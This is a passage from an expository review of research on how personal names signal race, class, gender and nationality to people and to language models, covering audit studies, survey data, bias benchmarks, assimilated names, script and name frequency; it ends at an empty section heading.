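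An employer who knew this could take the name Lakisha as a sign of a poor background as well as of race. But it would be an unreliable sign of background, because in the records from 1989 to 2000, the parents' circumstances and the other background measures explained only about 9% of the variation in the index among Black children.

Fryer and Levitt also looked for harm later in life and, in their 2003 working paper, reported "no negative causal impact" of a distinctively Black name. In the published article (2004), they more cautiously reported no negative relationship after controlling for a child's circumstances at birth. They see no conflict with résumé experiments, because an employer who discriminates by race will see the applicant's race at the interview anyway, so the name may only make the rejection come earlier.

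An experiment on American politicians tested the class explanation more directly. For *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021), Landgrave and Weller e-mailed state legislators in October 2018, posing as students who wanted help registering to vote. They used 12 full names and, in a separate survey, asked about 65 people to judge each one. The survey showed that names can match on perceived race but differ on perceived class. Raters saw Tyreke Brown and Jamal Gaines as Black equally often (84.6%), but 20% thought Tyreke Brown was working class, compared with 44.6% for Jamal Gaines.

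Legislators replied less often to e-mails sent under names that raters saw as working class, both across and within racial groups. The estimated relationship implies a reply rate about 7 percentage points lower for Jamal Gaines than for Tyreke Brown. But Landgrave and Weller compared only 12 names. They appear to have calculated their margins of error as if each of the 4,460 e-mails were separate evidence about class, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

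Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) note in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* that Butler and Homola had reached the opposite conclusion. Butler and Homola reanalysed an experiment that sent nearly 7,000 e-mails to state legislators under 123 names, and looked up real people with those first names in a voter database. Within each racial group, legislators were no more likely to answer a name whose bearers tended to be richer, better educated or more likely to vote. Adjusting for these traits also left the racial gap in replies unchanged.

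Butler and Homola used ten times as many names, so their result is less likely to be due to chance. But legislators respond to what they assume about a name, and voter records show only who actually has it. Crabtree and colleagues point out that Americans often misjudge economic conditions. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence against an effect of the bearers' actual class, but weaker evidence against an effect of the class that readers assume.

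Crabtree and colleagues ran five surveys on what people infer from names, with 11,530 participants and 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. On average, participants expected people with white or Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. In one survey, participants were also told the person's degree. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names when both had a high-school diploma or a degree from a public university. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

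Individual names also differed, though how much depended on the list. Three of the surveys used only 40 first names, all highly distinctive. At least 80% of people with each Black name were Black, and at least 90% of people with each of the other names belonged to that name's group. Seven of the 40 names differed detectably from their group's average on education, and five did on income. A survey with 200 first names, many of them less distinctive, found a wide range of class ratings within every group. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that using only highly distinctive names can remove much of the variation within groups that an audit might otherwise find.

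All of this evidence comes from people. If a language model makes similar associations, they should matter most when the prompt gives no other clue about class. A résumé lists degrees and jobs, but in a request for lunch ideas the name may be the only clue. The model's answer to a user called DaQuan can reflect everything the name suggests, including class, so an auditor who wants to know how the model treats such users should keep the class signal. An auditor who wants to attribute a difference in answers to race alone needs names that suggest the same class.

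### Names in place of nationalities

If certainty about the group matters, stating a person's nationality should affect a model more than giving a name that only suggests it. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Obscured but Not Erased*, using questions from BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test for stereotypes. In one question, an estate agent is selling an Indian family's home and an Iraqi family's home, and the model must say which is hard to sell because it smells. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown". The new version replaces the nationalities with names, so the homes belong to Santhosh's family and Hussein's family.

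The researchers chose ten first names for each nationality and created 9,240 altered prompts. They scored the questions without a clue as follows:

*bias = (share of wrong answers) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1)*

A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, and so does one whose wrong answers fit the stereotype half the time. A score of 1 means every answer is wrong and stereotyped.

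| Model | Bias with nationality | Bias with name | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.006 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.102 | 0.014 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.107 | 0.035 | 33% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.290 | 0.091 | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.046 | 0.012 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.027 | 47% |

Names produced less than half as much bias as nationalities in all six models, which newer ones have since replaced. Claude Haiku answered wrongly almost as often with names (59%) as with nationalities (62%), but the share of its wrong answers that fitted the stereotype fell from 73% with nationalities to 58% with names. It still jumped to conclusions, but the names were a weaker cue for which family to pick.

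Pelosio and colleagues report averages across names, so their results show that names are weaker cues than labels, but not which names are weakest. They acknowledge that some of the ten names for a nationality, such as Mohammed, are also common in other countries. The remaining bias could come from all ten names or mostly from the few that clearly point to one nationality.

### Degrees of gender

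The best evidence on single names concerns gender, where distinctiveness is easy to measure. For *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) chose 470 American first names that ranged from almost entirely male to almost entirely female. They asked four small open models whether each name was male or female and recorded the probability of the answer "female". That probability closely followed the real share of women among the name's bearers, with a correlation of 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Mistral 7B. (The researchers first sorted the names into ten bands and spaced the bands evenly, because most names lie near one extreme.)

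The researchers then tested whether these degrees of gender affect how the models identify a person's occupation from a short biography. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, half of them about women, with the original names and pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography, making more than 3.5 million prompts per model.

The more female a name, the more often Llama correctly identified dietitians with that name (a correlation of 0.68). For pastors the correlation was −0.55, so Llama tended to do better with more male names. The share of women among people with a name accounts for about 46% of the variation between names for dietitians and 30% for pastors (the squares of the correlations). The rest must come from something else about the names. For 11 of the 28 occupations, including teacher, dentist and professor, the correlation was between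 −0.2 and 0.2, so a name's gender made little consistent difference.

Because the model gives one answer per biography, changing the name can switch that answer abruptly. In an example from An and colleagues, Llama read about someone who runs a nutrition coaching practice. It answered "personal trainer" when the person was named Duc, Hunter or Dakota (30% of people with this last name on the list are women), and "dietitian" for Ivory (59% women), Laquinta and Bonnie. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how common such switches are. Other biographies will switch at different points or not at all, so the average over 270 biographies can still change gradually.

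An and colleagues also found that context changes a model's guess about gender most when the name is ambiguous. When the prompt mentioned an occupation such as nurse or comedian before asking about gender, the guess moved towards the sex that dominates the occupation. Bayes' rule predicts the larger shift for ambiguous names. If learning that someone is a nurse multiplies the odds of "female" by ten, the probability rises from 50% to 91% for an evenly split name, but only from 1% to 9% for a name that is almost always male. Three of the four models fitted this pattern. In the fourth, OLMo 7B, the occupation could change the guess even for strongly male or female names.

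## Westernised, mixed and respelled names

A student born Wang Meiling may introduce herself in Toronto as Michelle Wang. A Polish immigrant called Stefan may respell his name Stephen, and people with Thai or Chinese names usually write them in Latin letters in English. These are assimilated forms, meaning names adapted to or adopted from the majority culture. Pawar and colleagues found that answers leaned towards China less often for Jason and Cherry than for Chen, which suggests that assimilated forms draw fewer cultural presumptions. But their prompts left out surnames, and Michelle Wang's surname still suggests a Chinese background. With full names, the effects are mostly small and do not always go in the expected direction.

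Most of the evidence concerns English first names combined with surnames from the family's culture of origin, and one comparison concerns writing systems. None of these studies changes only the spelling of a name. Such a test would be hard to interpret because a model may receive Emily and Emilee as quite different sequences of tokens.

### Western first names and predicted maths scores

*Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* by Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024) measured how readily seven models, all now old, accepted sentences that linked a name to one of 730 descriptions. It used ten first names, without surnames, for each of 40 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and reported group averages. Llama 3 8B associated "good at math" with Chinese women's names. Despite its title, the paper does not test whether a model would judge a Chinese student differently if she called herself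 Jenny.

Siddique and colleagues also asked four chatbots to invent a character for each name while avoiding stereotypes. A simple classifier given only the characters' traits picked the right group out of 40 between 18% and 33% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. But they drew most of their names from clusters dominated by a single group, which tends to leave out assimilated forms.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) tested mixed names in *Name of Thrones*. They collected 100 first names and 50 surnames for each of five groups: white, Hispanic, Chinese, Indian and Thai. Combining names within each group gave 25,000 full names, and combining the white first names with the other groups' surnames gave another 20,000. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only a student's full name and asked it to predict the student's maths score at school or in the AMC 10, an American competition with a maximum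 of 150 points. Llama 3.2 refused most of the prompts but predicted competition scores and suggested wages.

The table shows how the average prediction changed when a white first name replaced a heritage one while the surnames stayed the same. The changes are calculated from the published averages.

| Surnames | GPT, school: boys | GPT, school: girls | GPT, competition: boys | GPT, competition: girls | Llama, competition: boys | Llama, competition: girls |
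|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
| Chinese | −2.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Indian | −1.5 | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Hispanic | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +1.7 |

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo conclude that Western first names raise the status a model assigns to East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls. Their figures support this for students with Thai surnames, whom Llama also suggested paying $0.80 to $1 more an hour if they had a white first name. But for Chinese girls, the gain in GPT-4o-mini was tiny, and Llama's prediction went down.

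These effects are smaller than some differences between the paper's own results for the same group. GPT-4o-mini's average school score for white boys is 84.7 in the main results but 81.2 in the comparison with mixed names, and their competition score drops from 133.9 to 122.8. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not explain these differences. They also report no significance test for the change from a heritage first name to a white one, and no results for single names. A teacher would normally have the student's work too, so the effects on real grading could be even smaller.

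### A weaker signal or a different one

An English first name could change a prediction by making the model less sure of the student's origin. By the Bayes account of distinctiveness, Michelle is weaker evidence of a Chinese family than Meiling. If the model averages over the possibilities, then

*score for the mixed name = w × score for the heritage name + (1 − w) × score for the white name*

where *w* is the weight the model gives to the heritage group. With the surname fixed, the score should move towards the white average, whether that is higher or lower, and should not go past it. The value of *w* should also be about the same for every question, because the name is the same. And if the prompt stated the student's ethnicity, the first name should stop mattering.

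Alternatively, the English first name may have its own effect by suggesting that the student's parents were born in the country or are well off, or that the family has adopted the majority's way of life. In that case, stating the student's ethnicity would not remove the effect, but stating where the student grew up might reduce it. The score for a mixed name could also fall outside the range between the other two scores.

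Most of the results for mixed names look like the effect of a weaker signal. All ten changes of at least one point go towards the white average without overshooting it, and the changes away from it are all 0.7 points or less. The shift towards that average explains how the same white first names can raise scores for Thai girls and lower them for Indian boys.

The predicted constant weight roughly holds for Thai girls but not for Chinese boys. For Thai girls, the white first name closes 72% of the gap to white girls in GPT-4o-mini's school scores and 76% in its competition scores. For Chinese boys, it closes 43% of the gap to white boys in school scores. Chinese boys are 8.5 points ahead of white boys in the competition, so the same weight would lower their score by almost four points, but their score barely changes. A signal about upbringing might affect school marks more than competition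 results, but the study didn't test this.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a Western name helps Asian girls escape the stereotype of the quiet, passive Asian woman, and that it makes Chinese boys benefit less from their group's strong academic reputation. These explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. The researchers didn't ask the models what ethnicity or upbringing each name suggested, which would have been an easy first step towards telling the explanations apart.

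### What people infer from an English first name

*Selecting Names for Experiments on Ethnic Discrimination* (Baert, Lippens and Van Borm, 2022) reports a survey that did ask those questions. In it, 190 Americans judged 192 full names, with about 25 people judging each name. For each minority group, half the names have an Anglo-sounding first name, such as Susan, and half an ethnic-sounding one, such as Mei.

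Sorting the Chinese and Japanese surnames in their published ratings gives these averages:

| Surname and first name | Number of names | Rated as Asian | Not rated as a first-generation migrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese surname, ethnic-sounding first name | 6 | 99% | 52% |
| Chinese surname, Anglo-sounding first name | 6 | 95% | 95% |
| Japanese surname, ethnic-sounding first name | 8 | 91% | 54% |
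| Japanese surname, Anglo-sounding first name | 8 | 75% | 97% |

When someone has a Chinese surname, an English first name hardly affects whether people recognise them as Asian, but it almost eliminates the impression that they were born abroad. The surnames are not the same in both halves of the list, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first name. Still, a difference of more than 40 points is too large for a few surnames to explain.

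If language models recognise Chinese surnames as well as people do, a weaker ethnic signal can't explain much of the drop in Chinese boys' predicted school score. Recognition falls by only about four percentage points, which would lower the score by about 0.2 points, compared with the actual drop of 2.1. Either the English first name affects the model mostly by suggesting something about upbringing, or the model relies less on the surname than people do. Asking the model to guess the ethnicity behind each mixed name would show which is more likely.

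The survey is less informative about social class. Baert and colleagues published the combined share of people who rated each name as working or middle class, which would not reveal a shift from working to middle class. That share is 91% for Asian names with an ethnic-sounding first name and 89% for those with an Anglo-sounding one.

Black American names differ from Chinese ones in that many of the surnames are also common among white Americans. On average, people recognised 67% of the names with an ethnic-sounding first name as Black, but only 36% of those with an Anglo-sounding one. Nobody thought Madison Bolden was Black. An English first name therefore makes the group harder to recognise when the surname is a weak cue, and mainly changes the apparent generation when the surname is a strong one. An audit that mixes both kinds of surname would average two different effects.

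### Mixed names on job applications

The best-known test of whether employers draw the same conclusions found no clear benefit in having a name like Michelle Wang rather than one like Fang Wang. Oreopoulos (2011) sent 12,910 made-up résumés to employers in Toronto and Montreal for *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* Among applicants with Canadian degrees and work experience, the estimated callback rate was 15.8% for English names, 12.5% for English first names with Chinese surnames, and 11.3% for wholly Chinese names. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

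Even the ranking of mixed and wholly Chinese names depends on an adjustment. Oreopoulos added the mixed names in September 2008, when the job market was getting worse, and the estimates correct for that. In the raw counts, mixed names did slightly worse than wholly Chinese names, 9.9% against 10.8%. The margin of error on the difference is about three points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from mixed names large enough to close most of the gap with English names.

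Callbacks for the study's ten mixed names ranged from none on 38 résumés for Jack Li to 8 on 44 for Amy Wang. Chance alone would produce a spread at least this wide about a fifth of the time, so these figures are no evidence that employers treat the ten names differently. Applicants called Lukas or Nicole Minsopoulos had a callback rate about four percentage points lower than applicants with English names. Both first names are familiar in Canada, so the foreign surname alone may have caused the difference.

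Oreopoulos contacted 300 recruiters about the findings. Only 29 replied, but they overwhelmingly said that employers take a foreign name as a sign of weak English. An English first name might ease that worry, but a Canadian degree and several years of Canadian work should already have done so, so the first name would matter more on résumés with a foreign degree.

The published counts offer no support for this. On résumés with a foreign degree, mixed names received 46 callbacks from 828 applications (5.6%), and wholly Chinese names 151 from 1,850 (8.2%). The weaker job market probably explains part of that shortfall, but there is no sign of a benefit. (The paper's regression table gives much higher rates for some of these mixed-name résumés, but those entries are identical to the ones for British applicants and look like a copying error.)

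An Australian experiment, *Racial Discrimination and White First Name Adoption* (Chowdhury, Ooi and Slonim, 2020), had a different result. In applications for both high-skilled and low-skilled jobs, a white first name with a Chinese surname meaningfully narrowed the gap in interview offers. The two studies may not conflict, because the Canadian estimate is so imprecise. Employers and jobs may also differ between the two countries.

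Job seekers who change their names often change other things as well. In *Whitened résumés*, Kang and colleagues interviewed university students from racial minorities about hiding or playing down signs of race in job applications. Some rejected the practice, while others thought it essential and used various techniques. Comparing whitened and original résumés therefore measures the effect of a new name only if nothing else differs.

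The interviews also suggest that people who adopt an assimilated form of their name may differ in outlook or background from those who refuse. If so, the form itself carries information about them, which a model could learn from the text it is trained on. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo cite research by Arai and Skogman Thoursie on immigrants in Sweden, where those who replaced a foreign surname with a Swedish-sounding or neutral one earned 26% more than those who kept theirs. Some of that gap may come from existing differences between the two groups rather than from the change of name.

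### The same name in another script

Writing a name in Latin letters is so common that most English-language audits don't treat it as an adaptation. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, tested whether it matters. They used 5,000 full names for each of nine ethnic groups, including Chinese, Thai, Russian, Iranian and white American names, and asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to predict each person's maths competition score and rate their authenticity. The English prompts gave the names in Latin letters, while the Chinese and Thai prompts gave them in either Latin letters or the script of the prompt.

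The researchers ranked the nine groups by average score in each condition and compared the rankings. For GPT-4o-mini's maths predictions, the three rankings with Latin letters were nearly the same (an average rank correlation of 0.94), and so were the two with Chinese or Thai script (0.97). The average correlation between the two sets was lower, at 0.66. In Thai prompts, Chinese names ranked first in Latin letters and sixth in Thai script. White names ranked third in Latin letters but first in both other scripts.

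DeepSeek's maths rankings hardly changed. All correlations between conditions were at least 0.90, and Chinese names always came first. Script therefore does not affect every model in the same way. Authenticity ratings were less stable in both models. When the prompt was in Thai, DeepSeek ranked Thai names fifth for authenticity if they were written in Latin letters and first if they were written in Thai script.

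The study calls this "script-gated bias" and describes some of the rankings as inversely correlated. For maths, an average of 0.66 means GPT-4o-mini's order changed considerably but did not reverse. Rankings can also exaggerate small differences, because when scores are close, a group can drop several places by losing a point or two.

Only part of the experiment compares a name with its original form, because Thai script is the usual way to write a Thai name but is foreign to a Chinese or Russian one. Chinese names may have fallen from first to sixth because GPT-4o-mini recognised fewer of them as Chinese in Thai letters, which would be another case of a weaker signal. Another possible explanation is that the script made the model draw on Thai writing about Chinese people. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a script may cue a cultural context, but leave the question to later research. As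 in their earlier study, they report results only for groups, so it is unknown whether some names change much more than others.

### Mistaking someone for the majority

An assimilated form of a name can protect someone from a stereotype but still lead to a worse answer. Suppose a chatbot has stored only the first name Michelle, and Michelle Wang asks how to celebrate the new year with her family. Advice about champagne and midnight fireworks contains no Chinese stereotype, but it doesn't help if her family celebrates Lunar New Year.

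People make this kind of mistake too, for example by assuming that a Buddhist called Susan Wong is Christian or not religious. In the survey by Baert and colleagues, 33% of people took someone with an Asian name for a Christian, an atheist or a person of no particular religion. The share rose to 51% when the first name sounded Anglo.

The bias score that Pawar and colleagues used would not detect the problem, because it counts only answers that lean towards the name's own country. If a Chinese user adopts an English first name and then gets fewer Chinese suggestions, the score improves, even if American suggestions have replaced them. To find this change, an auditor would also have to count answers that lean towards the majority culture, and compare them with the answers the model gives when it isn't told a name.

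## How often a name occurs in training text, and whom it names there

The names Michelle and Meiling suggest different cultures, but Michelle also appears far more often in English text. A model has more chances to learn about a common name, so some researchers suspect that rare names draw worse or more stereotyped answers. The evidence for this is weak and comes mostly from very old models. Even a common name can bring one particular person to mind, as Donald does.

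### Why rarity might matter

Some names occur many times more often than others in training text. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) gives counts for English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, the texts used to train Google's early language model BERT. James occurs 491,860 times, Carl 73,431 times, Tyrone 10,382 times and Jamal 6,292 times.

A model stores each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. When the model reads a sentence, it adjusts this list layer by layer to reflect the other words. The name Jordan therefore gets different numbers in a sentence about basketball than in one about the Middle East. The model learns both the starting numbers and how to adjust them, and it learns about a name mainly from passages that contain it.

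Suppose 5% of all mentions of people in the training text come from crime reports. For a typical name with 20,000 mentions, the share will be very close to 5%. A name with only 20 mentions could easily have none from crime reports, or three (15%), by chance. The model can't distinguish such an accident from a real pattern, so what it learns about the rare name may depend on the few contexts in which the name appeared. The training text also contains few examples of how other words change what the rare name refers to, so the model may adjust its interpretation of the name less from one sentence to the next.

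By itself, this account predicts that answers will vary more among rare names, sometimes in a flattering direction, but not that they will be more stereotyped on average. For that, the few texts that mention a rare name would have to be stereotyped themselves, for example because Thai names appear in English mostly in writing about Thai food and temples.

### Rare names in early language models

In the main study of this question, *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (2021), Wolfe and Caliskan examined BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, all released in 2018 or 2019. They labeled each of 3,757 American first names with the race and gender of most people who have it, then counted how often the names appeared in copies or approximations of the models' training texts. In the text for GPT-2, the median count was 13,593 for white men's names and 679 for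 Hispanic women's names.

To see how much a name changes with its context, Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained the name Taylor, which American parents gave to girls and boys about equally often in 1990. They replaced Taylor with each of the other names in turn, so that every name appeared in the same 1,000 sentences. For each name, they calculated

*self-similarity = average cosine similarity between the name's numbers in one sentence and its numbers in another, over all pairs of sentences*

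Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A high average, or self-similarity, means that the model's representation of a name hardly changes with context. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models, with rank correlations between frequency and self-similarity ranging from −0.52 to −0.76 depending on the model and layer. This may be partly because models split rare names into multiple tokens more often.

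The numbers a model uses to represent a name might change little from sentence to sentence for either of two reasons. The model may have overfitted, meaning it learned too much from a few contexts. Its layers then move the numbers away from their starting values and towards those contexts, whatever the sentence says. Or the model may have learned too little about the name, so its layers leave the numbers close to their starting values. Overfitting would be more likely to produce stereotyped answers, and learning too little to produce bland ones.

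Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that rare names were overfitted because these names seemed to end up further from their starting numbers. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that comparison. After fixing it, the researchers no longer found a significant link between a name's frequency and its distance from its starting numbers. Their finding that rare names change less with context still stands, but the reason is unknown.

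They also measured bias by comparing each name's numbers with those of two opposing lists of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones:

*association = (average similarity to the first list − average similarity to the second list) / standard deviation of the similarities to all the words*

The table shows how this score correlates with a name's frequency. The first two rows cover names that belong mostly to Asian, Black or Hispanic people, and the other three cover women's names. In every row, a positive figure means rarer names have less favourable or more stereotyped associations.

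| Word lists | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant or unpleasant, 25 words each | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant, 8 words each | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Career or family | −0.55 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| Maths or art | −0.31 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Science or art | −0.30 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

The paper's headline result is a correlation of 0.49 for BERT, which suggests that BERT associates rarer minority names with unpleasant words. That correlation disappears with the shorter word lists. GPT-2, the closest of the four models to today's chatbots, shows no link with either set of lists. Across the table, five correlations are above 0.1 and six are below −0.1, so rare names are not consistently worse off.

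The 0.49 correlation may also reflect differences between groups, because it pools names from three racial groups and both genders, and some groups' names are more frequent than others. In the Wikipedia text, the median name appears 21,857 times for Black men and 1,566 times for Black women. If BERT associated Black women's names with unpleasant words for some other reason, rarity would still seem to be the cause. Separate correlations within each group would have helped to rule this out.

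BERT shows the opposite pattern for women's names, associating more common names more strongly with family rather than career. One explanation is that each additional mention of a name like Mary or Elizabeth gives the model another chance to learn that it is a woman's name and to associate it with whatever the text implies about women.

The bias measure may also be sensitive to frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) tested this on simpler models that give each word a single fixed list of numbers. The researchers varied how often a reference word such as "he" appeared in the training text, while keeping the same pattern of which words occur together. Estimates of gender bias changed substantially. In one type of model, when "he" became rare enough, every word appeared to lean female. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022)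 raises a similar concern about names in the rest of its title, "but only via Name Frequency". BERT and GPT-2 work differently from these simpler models, but a correlation between frequency and a bias score should still be checked against the answers a model gives.

Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, studied answers from GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They took the 200 most and 200 least frequent names in 139 years of American birth records and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one question, a doctor tells someone to rest, and the model must work out that the person will want to take time off work.

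After the researchers trained the models on this kind of question, accuracy did not differ detectably between common and rare names. But two rare names were less likely to get the same answer than two common ones. The agreement score was only 1% to 2% lower for rare names, though the difference was statistically significant in all three models. We would expect this if rare names mainly add noise, and it does not show that the answers were stereotyped.

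Rarity in birth records is also a poor guide to rarity in text. The least frequent names in this study included Leuven (a Belgian city) and Navajo (a Native American people). Both words will appear many times in a model's training text, though seldom as first names.

### One famous bearer

A count of mentions leaves out whom the mentions are about. Distinctiveness, as calculated from birth records, gives every bearer of a name the same weight. In training text, people who are written about more often have more weight:

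*P(trait | name) = sum over all bearers of (bearer's share of the name's mentions × P(trait | bearer))*

In an invented example, 1,000 people share a first name. One is a senator mentioned 9,000 times in the training text, and the other 999 are mentioned once each. The senator is 0.1% of the people with the name but accounts for 90% of the mentions, so most of what a model learns about the name will be about the senator.

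Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, looked for this effect in models from 2018 and 2019. They gave each model texts that ended in a first name and checked which next word had the highest probability. One text began "A new report from CNN says that", and another introduced the person as "my best friend". The table gives the probability of the famous surname in the largest version of GPT-2. A dash means some other word or a punctuation mark was more likely.

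| First name | Famous surname | Rank among American men's or women's names, 1990 | After the CNN text | After "my best friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump | 15 | 99.0% | 34.1% |
| Hillary | Clinton | 788 | 91.6% | 46.5% |
| Bernie | Sanders | 757 | 95.9% | 24.9% |
| Marco | Rubio | 363 | 98.1% | – |
| Elizabeth | Warren | 5 | 90.1% | – |
| Robert | Mueller | 3 | 82.2% | – |
| Richard | Nixon | 7 | 17.3% | – |

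A famous surname is a sensible guess after a first name in a news report, but not after the first name of somebody's best friend. In sentences about a best friend, only Donald, Hillary and Bernie still led the model to guess a politician's surname. Donald did so even though it was a very common name, shared by many ordinary people. In the American media data for 2018, Donald Trump had about 2.8 million mentions and Elizabeth Warren had about 58,000. Many other well-known people are also named Elizabeth.

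The type of training text made a large difference. In the CNN context, the largest GPT-2, trained on web pages, completed the names of 62% of the people on a list of news figures, while the original GPT, trained on fiction, completed 7%. A model trained on Wikipedia did better with historical figures than with people in the news.

Shwartz and colleagues then had the models continue phrases such as "Donald is a", using common American names and the names of people in the news. They generated 50 endings per name and, for each pair of same-gender names, trained a simple classifier to tell which name an ending belonged to. The average score for the largest GPT-2 was 0.55, where guessing would give about 0.5. Bernie scored 0.97, Donald 0.92 and Hillary 0.87. Virginia and Irma were also easy to recognise, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a widely reported hurricane.

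Some of the endings were also unusually negative. In the medium-sized GPT-2, Donald's endings had an average negativity score of 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all names. But fame does not explain every such case. In the largest version, Alice's endings were the most negative, ahead of Donald's, and no Alice was on the list of people in the news.

These associations also affected answers on reading tests. The researchers wrote 26 short question templates, each with slots for two people's names, and swapped the names. A model that relied only on the text would choose the person in the same role both times. Five models trained on a standard reading test changed their choice in 7% to 16% of cases on average. Some names caused far more changes. In the large version of RoBERTa, the average was 10%, but the rate for Hillary was 35%. Emily (20%) and Christopher (18%) also ranked high, though neither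 was the name of a person on the news list.

Two other versions of RoBERTa were trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that use many names generically. They changed their choice in only 2.5% and 0.2% of cases. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that this training led the models to treat names as interchangeable. The two models also answered the test questions more accurately, so the names may have had less influence on their choices.

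It is unclear whether current chatbots still show the effect. In GPT-2, increasing the model's size alone did not remove it. Given only a first name, the smallest version added the news figure's surname for 23% of the people on the list, and the largest did so for 51%. Later training probably reduces the effect. The Winogrande results suggest this, and Eloundou and colleagues found a similar reduction for gender stereotypes. A current chatbot can identify Donald Trump, but this need not affect its career advice to another Donald. Testing whether it does would require comparing Donald with names that are similar in age, gender and frequency but have no dominant bearer.

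Famous namesakes could also distort what the names on an audit's list represent. Jamal is a common choice to represent Black Americans, and Bertrand and Mullainathan used it in their résumé experiment. But Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in 2018, is on the list of people in the news that Shwartz and colleagues used. A model trained on later news may associate the name with Saudi Arabia or journalism as well as with Black Americans.

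### Do newer models prefer popular names?

Two studies of newer models tested whether a name's popularity affects how often a model chooses it. In the first, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers from small models with downloadable weights. The models had to choose which of two first names better fitted the blank in a sentence, such as one about somebody filling out taxes or getting ready to start high school.

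The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the pairs combined names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half combined names of different genders from the same decade. The researchers put the names in random order and used a statistical model to separate the effects of popularity, age, gender, race and position. A positive popularity coefficient means that a model tends to choose the more popular name.

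| Model | Popularity coefficient | Odds of choosing the first name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.58 | 22 to 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.27 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 | 11 to 1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.03 | 2.5 to 1 |

All five coefficients are positive, but position has a much larger effect than popularity. With odds of 22 to 1, Phi chooses the second name about 4% of the time. Adding 0.58 to the log-odds raises this to about 7%. Bhetwal and colleagues don't define one unit of popularity, so it is hard to say how much two names must differ in popularity to produce this change. They also give no margins of error, and Llama's 0.03 may well be zero.

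The paper is also unclear about which models were tested. The abstract mentions six, but the paper lists five, which fits the total of 300,000 answers at 60,000 per model. The list includes Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), but the results are for Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion).

A preference for popular names would be a stereotype only if it depended on the sentence, for example if a model chose popular names for directors and unusual ones for people in trouble. A model that picks Jennifer over a less common name for a sentence about taxes may do so only because Jennifer is the more likely word. Bhetwal and colleagues found that some preferences varied by sentence, but their examples concern gender and age.

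The second study, *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), found that popularity had little effect. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with 152 popular names from mainland China and 200 from Taiwan. Each prompt listed ten names from each place and asked the model to pick the employee whose name suggested the best qualifications. Most models favoured the Taiwanese names.

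In most of the models, neither the number of people with a name nor how often it appears in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, explained these choices. Lyu and colleagues used the web count as a rough sign of whether a name belonged to a celebrity, so the result is also weak evidence that sharing a name with a famous person did not affect the choices. They attribute the choices mainly to a preference for certain written characters and to how the models split the names into tokens.

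These results are compatible. The first study used pairs of American first names and small models, while the second used full Chinese names in a list of 20. Both used mostly or entirely popular names, so they provide little evidence about rare ones.

Both studies also relied partly or wholly on official records of name popularity, which may not match what a model has learned. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compared official records of names in English, Spanish, French and German with the names that 19 recent models gave to fictional characters. The five names the models used most did not overlap with the five most popular registered names except in French, where Leo led both lists. But Leo made up 16.6% of the models' French characters and only 0.7% of registered babies.

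### How to test frequency properly

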